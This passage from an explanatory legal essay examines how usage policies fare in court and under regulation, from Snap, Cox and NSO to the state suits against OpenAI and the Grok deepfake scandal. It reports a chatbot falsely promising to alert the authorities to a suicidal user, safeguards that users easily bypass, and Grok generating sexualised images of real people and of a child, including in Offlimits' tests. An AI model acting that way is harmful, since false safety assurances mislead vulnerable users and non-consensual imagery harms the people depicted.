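Lawyers for injured people have since found a way round Section 230 by suing over the product instead of the posts. In May 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car ran off the road and hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat to use a filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Two of the families sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour.

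In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a lawsuit go ahead over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The parents of boys killed in a high-speed car crash had sued Snap. Section 230 did not apply because they blamed the company for making a dangerous product, not for anything a user had posted. Snap had warned users not to use the app while driving. It removed the filter a month after the ruling.

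Georgia's supreme court dealt with misuse more directly in 2022. A driver had allegedly used the same filter at more than 100 miles an hour and injured a man in another car. A lower court had held that Snap had no duty to design against a driver's deliberate misuse. The supreme court disagreed, ruling that a maker's duty to design with care extends to misuse it can reasonably foresee.

Claims about addictive design rely on similar reasoning. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first such case to reach a verdict, brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). It awarded her $3 million in compensation. It also awarded punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360,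 *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Meta's share of the total is 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

Kaley had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, although both set a minimum age of 13 for an ordinary account. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that Instagram did not allow younger children and that some people lied about their age to get in. But Instagram did not ask new users for a date of birth until December 2019, so when Kaley joined years earlier, a nine-year-old could sign up without lying. OpenAI's rule about parental permission, which it cites against the Raines, has much the same weakness. Google mainly argued that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network.

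The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed the following month, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports. Meta takes in its share of the $6 million in less than 15 minutes, so the number of similar claims is a larger risk. More than 1,000 school districts have sued social media companies, and in February a federal judge cleared the first of their cases for trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).

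It was the second verdict against Meta in two days, after one in a suit by the state of New Mexico. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) describes safety advocates as encouraged. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) is much warier, although it calls Meta a terrible company. A common objection to these cases is that an endless feed of dull videos would addict nobody, so a claim about the feed is partly a claim about the posts in it. That objection has some force in suits against social networks but much less in suits over chatbots, because the developer's model also writes the words.

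### Grokster, Cox and the rule on repeat infringers

In copyright cases, by contrast, courts have asked whether the company meant its customers to break the law. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for home taping merely because it sold video recorders, since people could use them lawfully. Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away file-sharing software, hoped the same reasoning would protect them.

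In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against two file-sharing companies, Grokster and StreamCast. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, and it inferred that aim from the companies' behaviour. They had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that had closed after losing in court. Their advertising income grew as more people used the software, and neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. Grokster had emailed warnings to some users after copyright owners complained, but it never blocked anyone. A clause telling users not to infringe copyright would hardly have changed the Court's view.

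Congress had already tried to make companies enforce such rules. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, online services can avoid paying damages for their users' infringement if, among other conditions, they adopt a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, tell users about it and reasonably implement it. Unlike Section 230, this safe harbour does not protect a company that ignores its own policy.

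Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of subscribers, lost the safe harbour that way. In 2018 a federal appeals court found that Cox had for years cut off repeat infringers and then quickly reconnected them. A Cox manager responsible for the policy had written "F the dmca!!!" in an email.

Sony and other music companies sued Cox as well. According to National Law Review, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of apparent infringement over about two years. Cox's contract forbade infringement, and it had escalating penalties: a warning after the second notice, suspension after further ones and termination after the thirteenth. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, Cox terminated only 32 accounts for infringement. It disconnected hundreds of thousands of customers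 for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court threw out the finding of liability on 25 March 2026, the same day as the Los Angeles verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its customers' infringement, and that knowing about it is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Thomas counted the warnings, suspensions and terminations in Cox's favour, writing that the company had "repeatedly discouraged copyright infringement", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rules internet providers are not liable for illegal piracy*.

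A policy that was too weak to earn the safe harbour in 2018 was thus good evidence of innocent intent in 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* says that even half-hearted discouragement is not encouragement. This reasoning is logical, but it rewards a company for having a rule and gives it little reason to enforce it well. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, warned that the ruling would make the safe harbour obsolete. The majority replied that the safe harbour only creates defences and does not make anyone liable, according to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*.

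Policies on repeat infringers still have legal value. A company can be vicariously liable, even without intent, if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. Cox escaped this liability at an earlier stage because it earned the same fee from subscribers whether or not they infringed. The safe harbour also protects websites that store users' files against claims that the websites themselves made the copies. But an internet provider that wants only to avoid claims like Sony's now has much less reason to cut anyone off.

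### The spyware maker and its customers

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, a program that can secretly take over a phone. WhatsApp sued it in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users. NSO replied that it sold only to vetted government agencies, which chose the targets. Its contracts also limited customers to investigating terrorism and serious crime. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said the targets included journalists, lawyers and human rights activists, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Court bars NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

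NSO had some grounds for pointing to its customers, since a government agency picked each phone number. But if the courts had accepted this argument, probably nobody would have paid damages, because foreign governments are largely immune from American lawsuits. NSO claimed to share that immunity, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in 2021. WhatsApp's main complaint was about what NSO had done to its system, and a contract between NSO and a police force could not authorise that, whatever limits it set on the use of Pegasus. NSO also admitted during the case that it had cut off ten customers for abusing Pegasus, which showed that it enforced its rules at least sometimes, but also that it could stop an attack.

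In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek. Hamilton cut the punitive award in October to about $4 million, nine times the compensation. She did not think she had enough basis to find NSO's behaviour "particularly egregious", the standard for a higher ratio, Courthouse News reports.

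Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, which probably matters more than the money. NSO had argued that such an order could force it out of business. She did not extend the order to Facebook or Instagram, so it protects only WhatsApp users, and only from NSO's spyware.

WhatsApp won a claim for breach of contract against NSO partly because its terms forbid people to reverse-engineer the app or send harmful code through it. NSO had usage rules for its own customers, but they did not protect it from liability. An AI developer whose model helped a customer attack someone would be in a somewhat stronger position than NSO, because it would not have built the model for hacking or broken into the victim's system itself.

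### Whose copy is it?

When a chatbot prints a song's lyrics or an image generator draws Darth Vader, the copyright owner can blame the developer by arguing either that the developer made the copy or that the user made it and the developer helped.

In the United States, the second argument has become much harder to win. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects *Cox* to protect AI companies as well as internet providers. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the *New York Times* and other news publishers proceed with claims that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). After *Cox*, the publishers agreed to drop those claims. Stein dismissed them for good in summer 2026 and refused to let two of the newspapers add new ones against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating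 the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The publishers can still pursue their main claim, that OpenAI itself copied their articles to train its models.

A German court accepted the first argument in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI said that its users were responsible because ChatGPT produced lyrics only when asked. The Munich court replied: "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this." It reasoned that the users had typed only simple prompts, while OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and was responsible for what it memorised, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

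The simplicity of the prompts matters because OpenAI could have blamed the user more plausibly if the user had pasted in half the song and spent an hour trying to get the rest. The ruling was also a first-instance judgment, and the European Audiovisual Observatory thought an appeal very likely.

The same month, the High Court in England held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The ruling seems to conflict with the German one, a contrast discussed in The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, but it concerned the model's files rather than who is responsible for its output. Getty had dropped its copyright claim over the output before the trial ended, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which did more to end that part of the dispute than a rule for users could have.

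A 2008 ruling by a US federal appeals court helps developers. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its servers, and the court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy, not Cablevision. Developers can argue that entering a prompt is like pressing that button. However, a Cablevision customer chose a particular programme and got exactly that, whereas someone who types only "Chewbacca" leaves the model to fill in details such as the fur, face and bandolier.

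Disney and Universal are suing Midjourney, an image generator, in a case filed in Los Angeles in June 2025. In its answer, Midjourney (2025) called its service an instrument that creates images only at users' direction. It cited terms that forbid users to infringe copyright and claimed the safe harbour, saying that the studios should have sent it the web addresses of specific images. It also argued that it cannot tell whether an image infringes without knowing how the user will use it, because fan art and satire may be lawful.

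That last argument is a fair objection to a blanket filter on famous characters, but Midjourney admits that it blocks nudity, even though many pictures of naked people are lawful too. It also admits that it can moderate prompts, has taken no measures specific to the studios' works and did not answer Disney's letter of December 2024 before the lawsuit. Its terms entitle it to end repeat infringers' accounts, but to keep the safe harbour it would have to show that it does so when appropriate. It would also have to persuade the court that a law written largely for services that store other people's files covers pictures its own model made.

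In July 2026 Midjourney argued that under *Cox* it is not liable for contributing to users' infringement, because it never encouraged them to infringe (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios replied that their complaints are full of evidence of intent and that Midjourney had not addressed vicarious liability (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). The two sides were still exchanging evidence at the end of September, when a magistrate judge approved a protocol for handing over Midjourney's training data (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*, 2026).

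The same studios have sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI makes images and short videos, and in May 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss either their direct or secondary claims. MiniMax had advertised Hailuo with pictures of the studios' superheroes, and Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the judge treated this as a plausible allegation of encouraging infringement. The studios also alleged that the output often contained costumes and backgrounds that nobody had asked for, which supports the view that the developer, not the user, made the copy. Although the judge had to assume that these allegations were true, the ruling indicates that *Grokster* survives *Cox*, and that a developer can lose the benefit of its rules by advertising what they forbid.

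### How the industries compare

Usage rules have helped companies far more when the legal question was what the company intended than when it was what the company itself had built or done.

| Industry | What the company offers the rule to prove | How far courts have accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Social networks | The user, or a child who lied about their age, was at fault | Section 230 usually covers users' posts with or without a rule. An age limit did not save Meta or YouTube from a verdict over design, which Meta has appealed. |
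| File-sharing software | The maker did not want people to infringe copyright | Hardly at all in *Grokster*, because the companies' conduct showed the opposite |
| Internet access | The provider discouraged infringement | Fully in *Cox*, despite weak enforcement |
| Spyware | Customers chose the targets and had promised to act lawfully | Not in NSO's case, though the judge greatly reduced the damages |
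| AI output and copyright | The user is responsible for the copy | A Munich court rejected it. No American court has decided the point in Midjourney's case. |
| AI and personal injury | The user caused the harm by misusing the product | No known ruling in the cases against OpenAI |

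## When the policy is used against the company as a broken promise

A company that cites its usage policy in court can expect questions about how well it enforced that policy. Some claimants base their whole case on the argument that the company told the public it would ban certain people or remove certain material, and then didn't.

American law offers two main ways to bring such a case. Users can sue for breach of contract if the company made them a definite promise and broke it. State and federal agencies can sue under consumer-protection law, which forbids businesses to deceive the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI defines deception under Florida law as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. An agency can sue whether or not the sign-up page created a binding contract,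 and an advertisement can count as much as the terms of service.

A bare prohibition doesn't fit either kind of claim well. "You may not harass people" is an instruction to users, and it does not become false when they disobey it. The legal risk begins when the company also says what it will do about harassment.

### A promise made by telephone

Section 230 would normally block a lawsuit over material that a website failed to remove, but the Ninth Circuit found an exception in 2009. Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) retells the case. A woman named Barnes discovered that her former boyfriend had posted nude photographs of her on fake Yahoo profiles. A Yahoo director promised her by telephone to have the profiles removed, but Yahoo did not act.

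Barnes claimed that Yahoo had handled the removal carelessly and that it had broken its promise. The court rejected the first claim because Section 230 gives companies immunity for what publishers do, which includes removing content. Both claims concerned the same inaction, but the court allowed the second to proceed because Yahoo's duty came from a promise it had made by telephone.

### YOLO's threat to unmask bullies

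YOLO was an app that let Snapchat users, mainly teenagers, ask questions and receive anonymous answers. It told new users that it would ban them for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. According to Judge Eugene Siler's opinion in *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc.* (2024), YOLO had ten million active users and at most ten staff. The plaintiffs alleged that it never unmasked anyone.

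Carson Bride, a YOLO user, received many humiliating and sexual messages. He searched the internet for ways to identify the senders, without success, and killed himself in June 2020. When his mother later wrote to the address YOLO gave for law enforcement, the email bounced. Customer service sent an automated message promising an answer, but she never received one.

The Ninth Circuit let his family and three other teenagers sue YOLO for misrepresentation, but not for making an anonymous app. Siler wrote that Section 230 does not immunise companies "from breaking their promises". He left open whether YOLO's statements were promises to the plaintiffs or only warnings to other people.

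The plaintiffs lost on that question even though nobody opposed them. YOLO had stopped paying its lawyers, so the plaintiffs asked the trial judge for a default judgment. The judge refused in March 2026 and dismissed the case in May (Goldman, 2026, *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up*). The judge held that "you will be banned" was a threat to bullies, and that their victims were not justified in relying on it. The judge also found words such as "harassing" and "inappropriate" too vague to enforce.

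The judge's reading follows the grammar but seems narrow. YOLO showed the notice to everyone who joined, and a teenager afraid of bullying would probably have found it reassuring. Goldman thinks the statements were never promises and that the Ninth Circuit gave grieving families false hope.

AI developers also address their usage policies mainly to the people who might break them. Under the judge's reasoning, a person stalked or defrauded by a ChatGPT user would struggle to show that OpenAI had promised them anything in its policy.

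### Meta's "appropriate action"

Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car-engine kit that he saw advertised on Facebook and never received. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy that looked nothing like the one in the advertisement. They allege in their lawsuit that Meta courted advertisers in China while knowing that nearly 30% of those advertisers' ads broke at least one of its rules, and that it told employees to ignore violations.

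Facebook's terms said that if Meta learned of harmful conduct, "we will take appropriate action", such as removing content, disabling an account or contacting the police. Facebook's community standards said that it removed content that defrauds people. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim but not the contract claims.

In September 2025 the trial judge, Jeffrey White, called the provisions "unambiguous and well-defined promises", according to MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads*. He also refused to apply Meta's cap on damages, which he found unconscionable partly because it was so low that nobody would bother to sue, according to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*. OpenAI's $100 minimum could face the same objection, although White was ruling on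 a company accused of knowingly profiting from fraud.

Meta has appealed, arguing that the community standards bind only users and that its terms "speak only in aspirational terms" about removing fraud, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Six consumer groups replied in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026) that an ordinary reader would take "will", followed by concrete examples, as a commitment, and that a disclaimer about other people's posts doesn't cover Meta's own promise to act.

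Goldman objects that Meta may only have been reserving a right to act, and asks who decides what is appropriate. Facebook removed the advertiser who cheated Calise, but the advertiser returned under another name. White acknowledged that judges could reasonably disagree about whether the terms are binding, and let Meta appeal before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit* (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

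"Appropriate" is hardly more precise than "inappropriate", so White's ruling is hard to reconcile with the dismissal of the YOLO case. One difference is that Meta's sentence describes what Meta itself will do. The alleged conduct is also more extreme. People can disagree about which responses to a scammer are appropriate, but nobody would include soliciting more of the scammer's business among them.

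### Why "safe" is not a promise

Courts are much less willing to enforce general reassurance. According to Goldman's *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim based on the dating app Grindr's statement that it provided a "safe and secure environment", treating the statement as a description of the app's moderation policy. American judges also call boasts "puffery" when they are so vague that no reasonable customer would rely on them, such as a café's claim to serve the best coffee in the world.

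Courts draw this distinction for practical reasons. A judge can check whether Yahoo deleted a profile, but "safe" gives no standard for deciding how many harmful messages are too many. If the word guaranteed that nobody would come to harm, a service would owe damages whenever its moderators missed a message that hurt someone. The judge in the YOLO case also worried that court review of a company's decisions about individual messages might interfere with the company's freedom of speech.

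The drawback is that a company takes the least legal risk when its statements are the least informative. Goldman's *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos* criticises the YOLO appeal ruling for letting people sue over almost anything a website discloses about itself. If he is right, candid companies will face more lawsuits than secretive ones.

### Zero tolerance and the regulators

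Government agencies have had more success than individual users. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, and the Los Angeles district attorney accused NGL, another anonymous messaging app, of falsely claiming that its AI filtered out cyberbullying. A similar assurance had failed to support a claim against YOLO, but NGL settled, agreeing to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to under-18s. The case also covered fake messages and unwanted subscription charges, so the payment wasn't only for the moderation claim.

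The FTC and the state of Utah brought a similar case against Aylo, Pornhub's owner, in September 2025. Aylo had claimed zero tolerance for child sexual abuse material. The agencies alleged that it had done little to block tens of thousands of videos and photographs showing child abuse or people who had not consented. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million and to set up a programme to keep such material off its sites. "Zero tolerance" is a factual claim about how a company treats violations, so investigators can check it against the company's records.

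New Mexico took Meta to trial, accusing the company of telling the public that its platforms were safe for young people while concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation. State investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual approaches they received. Meta's lawyers replied that the company worked to remove harmful material and warned users that some would get through. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law and set penalties of $375 million. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, which implies at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal.

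In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general over teen safety. Forty-two attorneys general had sued it in 2023, alleging that it misled the public about the risks to young users and collected children's data without parental consent. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion, whereas *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) says the states' consumer-protection approach won $942 million from Meta. The smaller figure may refer to a different case or to only part of the settlement. A settlement doesn't establish that Meta's statements were deceptive.

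Part of the states' case concerned figures that may well have been accurate. Meta had reported that bullying made up about 0.05% of the content people viewed on Instagram in the third quarter of 2021. In an internal survey, more than a quarter of users said they had witnessed bullying there in the past week. Both figures could be right, because at 0.05%, someone who looks at 2,000 posts in a week will see bullying once on average. But a parent who reads "0.05%" will probably conclude that a child is unlikely to see any. An AI developer that publishes the prevalence of violations will need to say how many people they affect as well as their share of activity.

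### The states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Sam Altman as a defendant. According to News From The States, the complaint opens with a screenshot from OpenAI's parental controls page, which describes ChatGPT as "Built with safety in mind". Florida responds "Not so" in the first numbered paragraph.

The Florida Attorney General also quotes OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The Attorney General calls the second statement false, alleging that the chatbot encouraged several young people to harm themselves. The complaint also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check and that the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. The Attorney General acknowledges that OpenAI introduced some parental controls in September 2025, but objects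 that they work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

None of the five kinds of deception Florida lists concerns the usage policy. The state relies mainly on OpenAI's marketing, and "core to our mission" is close to puffery. "Safe by default" is more specific, because it suggests that protections work without anyone switching them on. OpenAI can point out that in the full sentence it claims only that ChatGPT "helps".

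The complaint also cites two more specific commitments, one of which is OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly advanced AI. Florida alleges that the team received 1% to 2%, which anyone with the company's records could check. But probably few people subscribed to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power, so Florida may struggle to show that the pledge misled consumers to their detriment.

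The other commitment allegedly came from ChatGPT itself. Florida says the chatbot told Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in 2025, that it would alert the authorities if he gave specific, imminent plans, and then did not. If this is true, ChatGPT falsely promised a safeguard to someone who urgently needed it. Companies may be responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. OpenAI could answer that it warns users about mistakes, as it successfully argued in the Georgia defamation case, but a general warning seems a weak reply to a false statement about emergency help.

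On 14 October eight more states sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They say the company's 12+ and 13+ age ratings for its app contributed to a false impression of safety, and that users can easily get round some of its safeguards. A deception claim based on age ratings is promising because parents use ratings to decide what to install.

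The states want penalties, damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). These demands go well beyond correcting an advertisement. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

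OpenAI said in response to the eight suits that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections. These measures may help OpenAI resist new court orders. They don't show that its earlier statements were accurate when it made them, but the states haven't yet proved their claims.

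OpenAI's claim that it monitors and enforces its usage policies "with clear review processes" might give the states a better argument than the company's slogans do. The claim describes what the company does now, and internal records would show whether it is true. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they monitor and enforce their rules for companion chatbots, including age restrictions. A gap like the one between Meta's public rules and its internal chatbot standards would be useful evidence in a deception case.

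### Promising less

A company can reduce this risk most easily by rewording its promises. A lawyer can change "we remove" to "we may remove", delete "zero tolerance" and add that no safeguard catches everything. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that some chatbot companies have begun changing their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. These changes could include both better safeguards and vaguer wording, and nobody seems to have measured which is more common. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI made its statement about reporting dangerous users to the police firmer, so public pressure can outweigh legal caution.

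Vaguer wording may help users in one way, by being more honest. A parent who believes a claim of zero tolerance may supervise a child less than one who knows that the filters miss things. But few parents read the terms, and many more will see the advertisements. If a company softens its contract but keeps its confident marketing, parents lose a legal claim without becoming better informed.

Careful drafting doesn't remove all the risk either. White held that Meta could be liable even if it had technically taken "appropriate action", because California law requires a company to use its discretion in good faith. Consumer-protection law also covers omissions, so a company that promises nothing can still mislead the public by keeping quiet about a risk it knows of. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn people about ChatGPT's dangers.

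Users are probably worse off with vaguer promises. They lose a way to hold the company to its promises, and the company has less reason to check that its moderators do what it claims. A narrow promise would serve users better, such as having a person read every report of a threat to life within 24 hours. A company with enough staff could keep that promise, and a user could tell when it had failed. It would also give claimants an easy case whenever the company missed the deadline, which is probably why such promises are rare. Even OpenAI's firmer statement about the police leaves the company to decide which risks are serious enough to report.

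## Laws and court orders that demand working safeguards

The European Union, China and some American states now regulate usage policies or the safeguards behind them. A company cannot avoid these laws by promising less in its contract. Their requirements vary greatly, and the mildest law requires little more than a copy of the policy.

### A link to the policy, or a note that there isn't one

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, a developer that releases a new one in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, including any usage policy that applies. The developer must show this to regulators on request and give a version of it to businesses that build products on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the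 Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't specify what a usage policy should forbid, and it doesn't require the developer to enforce one. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. It includes a form on which the developer can link to its policy, attach a copy or state that it has none. A company could therefore satisfy this duty with a policy that it has no moderators to enforce, or with no policy at all.

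The code goes further on copyright. Developers that sign the copyright chapter agree to forbid infringing uses in their usage policies and to build proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output. The safety and security chapter, which covers the most powerful models, also requires real precautions. But the risks that every signatory must examine are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and the list doesn't include self-harm or sexual deepfakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

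### Rules that the company has to apply

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, requires them to explain their restrictions in plain language, including how they use software and human reviewers to moderate. They must also apply those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way, with regard for the fundamental rights of the people affected. Section 230 imposes no such duty on American services.

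Under the European law, a company that publishes good rules and then ignores reports of violations risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But the law bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, so failing to notice a violation isn't necessarily a breach. It is also unclear how far the law covers a chatbot's own answers, because lawmakers had in mind services that store or pass on what users provide.

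Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, must also assess the risks of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three risk reports assessed Grok, although X has built the chatbot into its platform. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems right, since people can use Grok without leaving X. The Commission began investigating X over Grok in January 2026 and had not finished by early December. So far, X's risk reports have worked much like an unenforced usage policy.

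Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required providers to act when they find someone using their service for illegal activity, for example by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the service. Providers must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. OpenAI could decide for itself whether to report the Tumbler Ridge killer's account, but a Chinese provider would have to report such an account if the use was illegal.

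The Chinese measures make providers responsible for generated content as its producers, so they cannot easily blame the user for what the model wrote. This also makes it less useful for a provider with weak controls to say that it found nothing. However, the content China forbids includes incitement to subvert state power. A duty to cut off and report users therefore applies to dissidents as well as fraudsters, and in China it probably works well against both.

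### Laws that weaken the legal shield

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes some of the protection that companies get from their contracts. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software as a product, while American courts have not settled whether chatbots are products. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some misuse.

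The directive bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person, so OpenAI's $100 cap would not apply to a claim under it. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Disclosure could weaken the defense of a company with a good usage policy if its internal records showed that hardly anyone enforced it.

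Blaming the user will still work in some cases. A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so a developer could argue that an injured user had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. But someone else's contribution to the damage does not reduce what a developer owes a victim. If a defective chatbot helped a gunman, the gunman's breach of the usage policy would not reduce the compensation the developer owed his victims.

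The directive has two large gaps. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data, but not invasion of privacy alone. A woman whose picture a chatbot had sexualised would need medical evidence of harm. The preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper column was not a defective product, although it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. AI developers will probably argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too.

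California's AB 316 is much narrower. It bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but a company can still blame other people. A company with a strict policy and weak controls can therefore say that the user broke the rules.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, let people sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings, and restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

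### Eleven days of Grok images

None of these laws prevented the Grok scandal. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that people on X could use Grok to edit pictures posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to depict children. xAI's usage policy forbade users to sexualise children throughout this period.

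The company limited image generation to paying users around 9 January. On 14 January, X announced measures to stop Grok's account on the platform from putting real people into revealing clothes. Two days later, the *Guardian* reported that it had still been able to turn photos of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis and post them on X.

Vergnolle cites a *Washington Post* report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year, according to one estimate. If both figures are right, xAI had roughly one safety employee for every 30 or 40 million users.

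### The test of 9 March

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, did not wait for the regulators. On 4 February it wrote to xAI and X demanding that they stop generating and distributing such images. It got no reply at first and took them to court, which led to Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026).

xAI and X said that they shared Offlimits' aims, and pointed to their terms of service, which forbid such content. They also described their safeguards. On 4 January xAI had added filters to reject requests for sexual images of children, and by 20 January it had tightened restrictions on showing real people in revealing clothes. People who wanted images from Grok's account on X now needed a paid subscription, so they could no longer be anonymous. The companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok still permitted intimate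 images of real people without consent.

The two sides met on 9 March. Offlimits said its tests had still produced such images, and xAI's lawyers asked for the prompts, accounts and dates so that the company could investigate. After the meeting, Offlimits gave Grok a photo of a real man and asked for a video of him slowly undressing. Grok made one without checking whether he had agreed. Offlimits also obtained a sexualised but not explicit image of a fictional girl, whom it described as about 14. It submitted the results as evidence for the hearing on 12 March.

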